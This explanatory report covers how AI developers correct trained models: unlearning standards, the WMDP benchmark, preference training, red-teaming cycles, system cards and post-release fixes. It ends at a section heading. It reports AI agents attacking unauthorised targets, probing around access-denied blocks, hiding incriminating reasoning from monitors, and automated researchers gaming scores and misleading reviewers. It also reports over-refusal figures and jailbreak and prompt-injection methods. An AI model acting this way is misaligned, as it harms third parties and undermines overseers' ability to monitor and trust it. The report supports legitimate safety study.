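# How AI labs correct their models after training, and the missing tools for removing harmful content

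## What does it mean to correct a trained model, and what would count as removal?

Remediation is anything a developer does to correct a fault in a trained AI model. The fault may be a behavior, such as agreeing with whatever a user says, or knowledge, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. Developers respond by training the model further, putting filters around it, rewriting its instructions, going back to an earlier version or restricting who can use it. Critics call many of these corrections patches because, they argue, they change when a harmful output appears but leave its source in the model or its training data. To judge that criticism, readers need to know where in a model a correction can act and what a model would look like if the harmful content were actually gone.

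### Where a correction can act

A large language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights together hold what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a training algorithm automatically adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

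In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection and picks up facts, languages and styles. Post-training is all the later training that shapes how the model behaves. Developers train the model on example answers and on people's preferences between answers, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Post-training adjusts weights that already encode what the model learned in pretraining.

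Removing something from a trained model is difficult mostly because no single weight corresponds to a fact. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast a model with a database. An administrator can find a database record and delete it, but there is no clean way to find and delete one training example in a model.

Other safeguards work outside the weights. A system prompt is text that the developer adds to every conversation, often to steer the model away from certain content. An input classifier can block a user's request before the model receives it, and an output classifier can withhold the model's answer. Developers can also limit who gets access to which model. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proposed giving everyday users a model without hazardous knowledge and giving approved virologists and security professionals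 the unrestricted one. All of these safeguards depend on the developer running the model on machines it controls. Anyone can download and modify the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the filters. What remains in the weights matters much more for these models because the developer cannot enforce outside safeguards or recall the copies.

### Three kinds of harmful content

Hazardous knowledge is information that would help someone do serious damage, for example with a pathogen or malicious software. Much of it is dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. In virology, the standard example, vaccine researchers and attackers need many of the same facts.

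Harmful tendencies are ways of behaving, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). A model can be sycophantic without containing any dangerous facts.

Memorised data is training text that the model can reproduce, such as a private address or a passage from a novel. Developers have already faced regulators and courts over it. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites the €15 million fine that Italy's data-protection authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024, which a court later overturned, and the lawsuits that several newspapers have brought against OpenAI and Microsoft.

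A fix for one of these problems may do nothing for another. With memorised data, the person who complains can usually point to the record, and the developer can search outputs for its exact words. That kind of search doesn't work for flattery, because a flattering reply need not contain any forbidden phrase. Training a model to be candid also doesn't remove memorised data, such as a person's phone number.

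Hazardous knowledge is hard to list for a different reason. It is scattered over many documents, and somebody has to decide where it begins. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", gives the example of bomb-making, where somebody must decide whether the model should lose only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. A wide boundary leads to the problem of entanglement, which means that harmful and harmless knowledge share the same weights, so removing one damages the other.

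When correcting a tendency, the developer has a handful of examples of the bad behaviour and wants the correction to apply in situations the examples don't cover. In *Position*, a paper on controlling what models can do, Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) doubt that the usual method, training on human preferences, achieves this. They say it at best suppresses the unwanted behaviour, and that the preferences the model absorbs may be wrong for situations outside the training examples.

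### One fact in three models

Take an invented fact: a compound called veltrane, which does not exist, explodes above 41 °C.

Model A's pretraining data included a fact about veltrane, and its developer later trained it to reply "I don't know" to any question about veltrane. Model B's pretraining data also included the fact, but its developer then changed the weights with a method that we will assume removed the fact completely. Model C never learned the fact, because its developer removed every mention of veltrane from the data before training began.

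A user asks each of the three models at what temperature veltrane explodes. All three reply "I don't know", and the user cannot tell them apart.

Model A illustrates suppression, where the model still has the knowledge or tendency but no longer shows it under ordinary use. Model B illustrates removal, where the model behaves like one that never learned the content, even under strong tests. Model C, which B has to resemble, never learned the content because data filtering kept it out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes real models built this way, with material on biological hazards filtered out.

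The difference shows when someone tries to recover the content. Yoon and colleagues cite several experiments in which paraphrases, questions in other languages or a little extra training brought back content that a model had supposedly forgotten. A relearning test checks for this systematically by retraining an unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts and seeing whether others return. Retraining model A on the colour and melting point of veltrane may also bring back the 41 °C figure, while model C has no such figure to recover.

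The three identical replies are a simplification, because models often guess. Model C, which never read about veltrane, might well answer "around 200 °C". Model B would then have to guess in the same way to count as a case of removal. A flat refusal is therefore poor evidence of removal and can even be evidence against it.

### The retraining standard

Most of the literature uses "unlearning" broadly, to mean changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or the influence of specific data. The formal standard for unlearning comes from privacy research on how to delete one person's records from a model already trained on them.

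Let D be the training data. The forget set F is the part of D whose effect the developer wants to remove. The retain set, D \ F, is everything else, on which performance must hold up. Write A(D) for the model that results from training on D, and U for the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every choice of F,

distribution of U(A(D), F) = distribution of A(D \ F).

*Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) credits this definition to a 2019 paper. The definition uses the word "distribution" because training involves chance. Two runs on the same data start from different random weights and take the examples in a different order, so they produce slightly different models. Unlearning therefore has to produce the same distribution of possible models as retraining would, not just match a single retrained model. Xu and colleagues point out that agreement on a finite list of questions does not establish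 that the distributions are equal.

A looser version borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting how much any one record can affect a result. For every set S of possible models it requires

Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other.

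This standard requires removing the influence of the forget set, but the model can keep whatever it would have learned from the remaining data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a training set of shapes, where the forget set contains two circles and a star. A model retrained without them still classifies the two circles correctly, because plenty of other circles remain, but it gets the star wrong, because stars were rare. Perfect unlearning must reproduce both results. Similarly, if eleven papers give veltrane's 41 °C and the forget set contains only one of them, an exactly unlearned model may still state the figure.

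Bogen and colleagues found the same gap in an image generator called CommonCanvas. Its training data had no in-copyright pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which he appeared incidentally, but the model could still draw him on request. Widening the forget set helps only up to a point. To be sure of removing Spiderman, they suggest, a developer might have to remove data showing comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue.

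For hazardous knowledge and harmful tendencies, the useful comparison is with a model that never trained on any example of the content. Triantafillou and colleagues sketch such a definition. The developer supplies some examples of a behaviour, and the corrected model must match one retrained after removing every example of that behaviour from the training data. They concede that in practice nobody may be able to identify all of those examples.

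Researchers disagree about what "unlearning" should mean. Triantafillou and colleagues would call the older, record-by-record standard "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of whole concepts. Yoon and colleagues would instead use "unlearning" only when the forget set is precisely specified, and use other words for the rest. Both groups agree that a claim of unlearning means little unless the person making it specifies which retrained model the result should match.

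### Why developers do not simply retrain

Retraining without the offending data meets the standard by definition, but it is slow and expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources to develop a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Retraining also discards the existing model, so the developer would have to repeat the post-training.

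A developer that did this for every fault would never finish. Bogen and colleagues mention that it could handle many deletion requests in a single run, which lowers the cost of each. But the model in use keeps its faults until that run ends.

No exact method short of full retraining fits today's models. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a research competition, notes that the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in networks of this type is to retrain all or part of the model. The best-known partial scheme, SISA, splits the training data into shards and trains a sub-model on each, so a deletion request requires retraining only the sub-models that used the data. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, judge such schemes rarely practical for large language models because they need a special training process and much more storage. A developer also has to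 adopt SISA before training, so it doesn't help with a model already trained without it.

Even a developer that can afford to retrain a model must first know which data to leave out. Estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour is called data attribution, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe it as an open research problem. If the developer misses some of the responsible examples, the retrained model may show the same fault.

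### WMDP, the usual yardstick

Almost nobody can afford the retrained model, so researchers who study dangerous knowledge generally use other measures, most often the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). This multiple-choice benchmark stands in for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it with a consortium of academics and consultants. TIME reported in March 2024 that they had paid the experts $200,000. The first release had 4,157 questions. The peer-reviewed version that Li and colleagues published later that year has 3,668, as does Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, the copy in a UK government library of AI tests.

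The designers had to test for dangerous knowledge without publishing any. They began with threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how an attacker might proceed. The one for a biological weapon runs from the idea through design, building and testing to release. The experts then wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous material. One sample question is about a feature of the Epstein-Barr virus that is useful for studying herpesviruses. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The team dropped any question that an expert flagged as sensitive, had two more specialists check each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material, and took legal advice on export controls.

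Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. GPT-4 scored 82% on the biology questions, but TIME cited research from that time suggesting that it helped would-be attackers no more than the internet did. Li and colleagues consider a low score more informative, because a model that scores low probably lacks the knowledge an attacker would need. They had some evidence that scores on the public questions reflect knowledge of more sensitive material. They withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and two models scored about as well on these as on the public set, both before and after an unlearning method lowered their scores.

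That is decent support for WMDP as a measure of what a model will answer, but much weaker support for any claim about what the weights contain. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology made this objection to TIME when the benchmark came out. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression, since it has no defined forget set and no retrained model for comparison. It also covers only hazardous knowledge, so it does not test for sycophancy or memorised addresses.

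A multiple-choice score cannot always show whether a fact has been removed from a model. If the veltrane question offered four temperatures, Li and colleagues' method would count whichever letter the model rates most probable as its answer, and ignore the model's prose. Model A, which has only learned to say "I don't know", may still rate 41 °C highest, revealing that the figure is still there. But if its developer had scrambled the model's internal signals whenever veltrane came up, its choices would fall to chance, about 25%. Model C would score the same, yet model A's weights might still contain the figure. A score far below 25% would indicate that the model can still identify the right answer, because it could not avoid that answer so consistently otherwise.

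## How do labs correct a model by training it further?

Retraining a model from scratch for every fault would cost too much, so labs usually give the existing model more post-training. Testers look for a fault, and the developer writes or generates examples of better behaviour and trains the model on them. The developer then checks whether anything else has got worse, and the process repeats.

### The break-fix cycle

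*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives an unusually plain account of this work. It describes the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used on Phi-3, a family of small language models, the smallest of which could run on a smartphone.

In each round, Microsoft took public safety datasets, had GPT-4 write new responses for some of them, and added in-house examples aimed at faults its testers had reported. It mixed these with ordinary preference data and trained the model on the mixture. It then automatically tested each version for safety and general quality and chose the best ones as release candidates. A red team, which attacks a model to find its faults before other people do, tried to make the candidates produce harmful content. The team's findings and the test scores determined what data the next round needed.

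The red team imitated two types of attacker. The low-skilled attacker asked directly for harmful content, either in a single message or over a conversation that GPT-4 conducted automatically. The intermediate attacker disguised the request in a simple code, used publicly available jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules), or started with innocent questions and escalated.

After several rounds, the Phi-3 models gave 75% fewer harmful responses on average to a set of the red team's prompts. The team wrote these prompts to provoke harm, so ordinary users would see harmful responses less often, both before and after the training. The team's findings also guided the corrective data, so the drop is good evidence that the cycle reduces the kinds of faults testers have found, but weaker evidence about attacks nobody had tried.

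Later testing found one such gap. Microsoft had tested the original Phi-3 only in English, so it recruited fluent speakers of Chinese, Spanish and Dutch to help test a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE. The model usually refused direct requests for harmful content in all four languages. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language, including English.

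The check for regressions matters because a model that learns to refuse harmful requests often starts refusing harmless ones too. Microsoft measured this with XSTest, a public set of 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (Microsoft's earlier model) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
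| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3-small refused nearly every harmful prompt but also about a quarter of the harmless ones. Microsoft describes this as a well-known trade-off, though its severity seems to vary a good deal between models. Meta's Llama model refused slightly more harmful prompts than Phi-3-medium and about a fifth as many harmless ones.

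### Example answers, preferences and graders

The simplest kind of corrective training is supervised fine-tuning. The developer supplies prompts paired with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. To build model A from the veltrane example, the developer would collect many questions about veltrane and pair each with "I don't know". The training data contains no examples of answers to avoid.

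Preference training adds the bad answer. Microsoft used a common version called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model from before this training as a reference. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability in the frozen copy. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

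loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln( π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x) ) − ln( π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x) ) ] ),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Each inner logarithm is a log-ratio. It is zero when an answer is as likely as it was in the frozen copy, positive when the answer has become likelier and negative when it has become rarer. The developer sets β, which governs how strongly the loss holds the model near the copy.

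Suppose the prompt is "At what temperature does veltrane explode?", the preferred answer is "I don't know", the rejected answer is "41 °C", and β is 0.1. Before training, the model and its copy are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. Since σ(0) = 0.5, the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +1 for the preferred answer and −3 for the rejected one. The model is now about 2.7 times as likely as before to say "I don't know" and about a twentieth as likely as before to say "41 °C". The difference between the log-ratios is 4, and multiplying it by β gives 0.4. Since σ(0.4) is about 0.599, the loss is about 0.513.

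The loss has fallen by only a quarter, although the bad answer is twenty times rarer. With β at 0.1, the difference between the log-ratios would have to reach about 22 before the loss dropped to 0.1, so training can keep increasing it for a long time. The loss depends only on this difference, so it would also be 0.513 if "I don't know" had become no likelier and the log-ratio of "41 °C" had fallen to −4.

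The formula measures only the probabilities a model assigns to two pieces of text, so two models that assign the same probabilities get the same loss, even if one of them still stores the 41 °C figure and the other doesn't. It also ignores every answer outside the pair. If the model originally gave "41 °C" with probability 60% and "I don't know" with probability 20%, the training above changes these to about 3% and 54%. The other 43% belongs to answers outside the pair, which could include "forty-one degrees Celsius". Developers use many pairs with varied wording to cover such answers, but the loss still measures only the model's outputs.

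With reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the right answer in advance. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader can be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or another AI model following written instructions. OpenAI told reporters that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, was its first model trained with significant supervision from other models, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026).

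Reinforcement learning suits faults that show up over a long task, such as an agent (a model that acts through tools) deleting files it had no permission to touch. Its weakness is that a model may get a high score from the grader without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking, and training then reinforces that behaviour. Developers can penalise cheating, but only when the grader detects it. And because the grader scores what the model produces, reinforcement learning gives no more direct access to stored knowledge than DPO does.

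### Corrective training in recent system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment work at every stage, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. OpenAI trained Astra on many varied examples of how its Model Spec, the company's written rules for model behaviour, applies in real situations. It also taught the model to work through particular difficulties, such as using common sense as an agent or responding to signs of a mental health problem.

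For attacks, OpenAI has automated the "break" half of the cycle with an AI red-teamer called GPT-Red. It generates prompt injections, which are malicious instructions, often hidden in a web page or document that an agent reads. OpenAI then trains Astra to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. On OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra. But an attacker needs only one success, so even a small failure rate per attempt can add up over repeated tries. Using 1,810 selected attacks, an outside company, Gray Swan, estimated that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

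A model could also learn to recognise the particular attacks in its training data and stay vulnerable to others. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had generated none of the training data. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company also reran jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that old faults had not come back. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. Because Astra still answers some of those requests for other users, it must still have the knowledge needed to answer them.

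One serious fault appeared in the Hugging Face incident, when agents running on earlier OpenAI models attacked the AI-hosting company of that name while working on very hard cybersecurity test problems. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to strengthen its alignment training and the thresholds that models must meet. It then built a test based on the same kind of problem. Each task had a flag to capture on an authorised target and a second, easier flag planted in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model was not authorised to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none.

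OpenAI says that it did not build training tasks to match this test, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions wherever they came up in training. If so, what Astra learned carried over to a new situation. Results were more mixed in two other tests that OpenAI built after Astra's training ended. Astra never tried to get around a refusal by the automatic reviewer that checks an agent's commands, while Sol tried in 5% of runs. But when a warning such as an access-denied error blocked it, Astra still looked for another route in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

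The UK's AI Security Institute found a clearer limit when it put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked open-source software projects outside the task. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, that fell to 2 of 500. Astra often wrote in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, so the institute could not tell how far the results predict real attacks. Still, the test closely resembles OpenAI's planted-flag test, where Astra had a perfect score. Training had taught Astra to respect some boundaries much more reliably than others, and the clearer instruction made more difference than one would expect if Astra had fully learned the principle behind them.

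Corrective training also depends on seeing a model's faults, which is harder with Astra. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there and better able to control what it writes, and this control grew during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not directly grade the chain of thought to any significant degree, which would have encouraged the model to leave such information out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

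Progress is uneven at Anthropic as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations. It was also slightly more likely to give a harmful answer to a single request, mainly about illegal drugs. As a coding and computer-use agent without its production safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Phi-3 had changed in the opposite direction, refusing more and helping less.

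Anthropic has widened its search for faults. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) mentions new alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. But Anthropic does not always train out a known fault before releasing a model. For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it dealt with some child-safety problems largely by changing the system prompt and left the training fix to future models.

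### Handing the cycle to AI researchers

This cycle moves only as fast as people can propose each fix, run the training and inspect the results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that did much of this work by itself and reduced sycophancy, political bias and one family of jailbreaks. A larger, later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 the job of correcting ten faults in other models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

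For each fault, they picked a small open-weight model (roughly 2 to 7 billion weights) that clearly had it. Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers, all running on Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a training method, wrote it up, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. They could read one another's results on a shared forum. The rules barred them from using the benchmark data or copying answers from a stronger model.

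The score measured how much of the available improvement a method achieved. For each benchmark it was

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

A model that went from 40% to 85% would get 0.75, because it gained 45 of the 60 points between its starting score and 100%. For each fault, the researchers combined three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which drops sharply if any one score is low. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a single zero makes the whole result zero. Combining benchmarks seems to have mattered, because optimising on just one did not produce a correction that generalised.

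With several benchmarks, the corrections did generalise. For all ten faults, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. The selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the fault in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios and holds a conversation designed to bring out bad behaviour.

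For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers who had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while the humans closed 20%.

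That contest favored the automated researchers. The humans could not see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the automated figure is the best of about 150 scored attempts, some of which will have been lucky. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not call it a direct comparison. A fairer reading is that automated researchers can try far more fixes than people can, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the study paid its human participants. In a separate test, the automated researchers did about as well when they started from a human idea as when they chose their own.

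The corrections had side effects, most consistently on instruction-following. Each corrected model had to pass a check on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. Knowledge held up for eight of the ten reported methods. Mathematics held up for seven, but fell by 10 points in the model corrected for reward hacking. Instruction-following fell in all ten, and by 9.5 to 12 points in the models corrected for prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violations and hallucination. A ten-point loss would be a serious regression in a commercial product, but these models still passed. The check used only 200 to 300 questions per subject, and a model failed only if the loss was statistically clear, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged.

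Some of the automated researchers also cheated. A monitor found 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In most of them, the researcher retrained the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, it copied a benchmark's format into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these became a reported method. Chen and colleagues warn that a model that tries harder to win might manipulate the evaluation itself.

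The study's last experiment came closer to what a lab does in production. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It had to correct all ten faults together, because fixing one can worsen another. It could create training data but not new methods. In about 60 hours, using about 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Petri audits supplied both the target and the final score, so the result lacks the independent test that the main experiment had.

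Chen and colleagues add that all their measures are proxies for behaviour in real use, and that the approach works only for faults that someone already knows how to measure. They also did not test whether the corrections survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a lab would need to know if it kept training the corrected model. Such a test would also help show whether the source of the fault remains, since a correction that later training wears away probably only suppressed the fault.

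### What labs do not disclose

System cards cover a model's behaviour in much more detail than the developer's corrections to it. OpenAI describes Astra's alignment values training in one paragraph, which omits the number of examples, their source, the graders' instructions and how heavily the graders penalised cheating. It also does not mention any correction that OpenAI tried and abandoned.

Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which change produced which improvement. OpenAI's headline comparisons are between Astra and a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also came from the company's largest training run so far, which used a different mix of pretraining data. The fall from 55.4% to zero on the planted-flag test might be due to the penalties for cheating, the new data, the values training or some combination of them. Microsoft's Phi-3 results are easier to interpret because they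 compare the same models before and after the corrections, although Microsoft said only that there were "several" rounds.

Developers also withhold some test results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of an earlier Anthropic model, the blogger thezvi complained that a lab had described tests as informative without publishing the results.

Before each training run, Chen and colleagues required their automated researchers to write down the training objective, how they had built the data and what settings they would use. A monitor rejected any method whose code did not match the description. For Anthropic's own production training, Chen and colleagues give a final score but no such record. They compare Sonnet 5's 2,400 examples with two openly published projects, one with about 300,000 preference pairs and the other with over 1.4 million human comparisons. This comparison does not show how many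 examples Anthropic used to align Opus 4.8.

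## What do labs do when a fault appears after release?

Corrective training takes time, and people keep using the faulty model in the meantime, so developers usually start with something quicker. Roughly from fastest to slowest, they can rewrite the system prompt, add or retune a classifier, restrict a feature or who can use it, go back to an earlier model, or retrain. They can also withdraw the model within hours, but this is a last resort because it is the most disruptive option. Only retraining alters the model's weights, though going back to an earlier model replaces them with an older set.

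### Rewriting the instructions

The system prompt goes into every conversation, so one edit reaches all users at once. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can change a model's behaviour quickly without a full update. He was discussing Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X.

Over the July 4 weekend in 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model restored some outdated instructions. The next day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

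Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the explanation that xAI gave later that week. xAI had experimented with the instructions and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including instructions not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok's reply to a hateful post could therefore be hateful too. xAI deleted the outdated code, restructured the system and published the new system prompt.

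xAI's apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), called the cause "independent of the underlying language model". The experiments support that as an account of what set Grok off. But an instruction to match a post's tone contains no praise of Hitler. Grok must have drawn that from the posts it was reading, from its training or from both, and xAI announced no change to the weights. Czopek also thought that training had probably played a part.

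Within a week xAI was editing prompts again, this time for its newer model, Grok 4. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, recorded the changes. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" jokes. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI instructed Grok in the prompt to distrust outside sources about its identity and to rely on its own analysis, and later had to tighten the wording. After the July posts, xAI had removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt, but The Decoder, a technology news site, found a similar permission in Grok 4's.

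Anyone could read these edits because xAI had published the prompts. The New York Times tested the effect of the July edits by asking Grok political questions before and after them. The Decoder reported that by 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions. Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. A few sentences in a prompt can therefore change a model's answers considerably without removing all of its earlier tendencies.

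### Adding or retuning a classifier

A classifier lets a developer block one kind of request while keeping the rest of the service running. Anthropic used one to bring back Claude Fable 5 after a government order forced it offline.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Both use the same underlying model, so any skill in Mythos 5's weights is also in Fable 5's.

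On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, the company argued that one narrow finding did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use. It later reported that every other model it tested could produce the one exploit in the Amazon report. (An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.)

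Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the fix on 30 June, the day the government lifted its order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in the report. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) notes that Anthropic added the classifier instead of changing the core model.

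Anthropic says the classifier blocks the one reported technique in over 99% of cases, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune to every technique. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers found them extraordinarily strong. Few fixes get that much outside checking. But the center tested the safeguards around the model, and the model may still have all the knowledge they block.

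Classifiers also make mistakes, and because dangerous requests are rare, most of the requests they block may be harmless. Suppose 100 requests in a million are dangerous, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. It will block 99 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

Anthropic deliberately accepts many of these errors. Its classifiers block a margin of probably harmless requests, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only those requests. The June fix made Fable 5 flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

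Anthropic later loosened its biology safeguards for Fable 5. It had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, with advice from outside experts, then produced new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, but it still sent dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to that model.

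This update changed only which questions Fable 5 would answer, not what it knew about biology. Anthropic can change these limits again at any time, and in the next version it changed the ones on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false alarms, partly because users may now use the model to find software vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Finding vulnerabilities was most of what the Amazon report had shown Fable 5 doing in June.

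### Limiting a feature or its users

Sometimes a developer disables a feature or restricts it to certain users. xAI did both in January 2026, after people used Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children.

The company first limited image generation and editing, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The following week, on 14 January, X announced "technological measures" to stop any user from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. X also restricted image creation and editing through the Grok account to paid subscribers, calling this an extra layer of protection in a statement quoted by Channels TV (2026). DW reported that X had also begun blocking some image requests by location.

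X did not name a cause or specify the technological measures, so outsiders could not tell whether it had added a filter, edited the instructions or retrained the model. But anyone with access could see whether the restriction worked, and at first it seems to have worked badly. The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make such edits, and TechSpot (2026) cited reports that the restriction was simple to get around. The European Commission said it would assess the changes. A subscription requirement only reduces the number of people who can ask for an image and leaves the model able to produce it.

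Some restrictions on users are meant to last. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Axios reported that OpenAI was limiting the model's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 in a similar way. Both developers want to keep the capability in the weights because people defending computer systems need it too.

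### Returning to an earlier model

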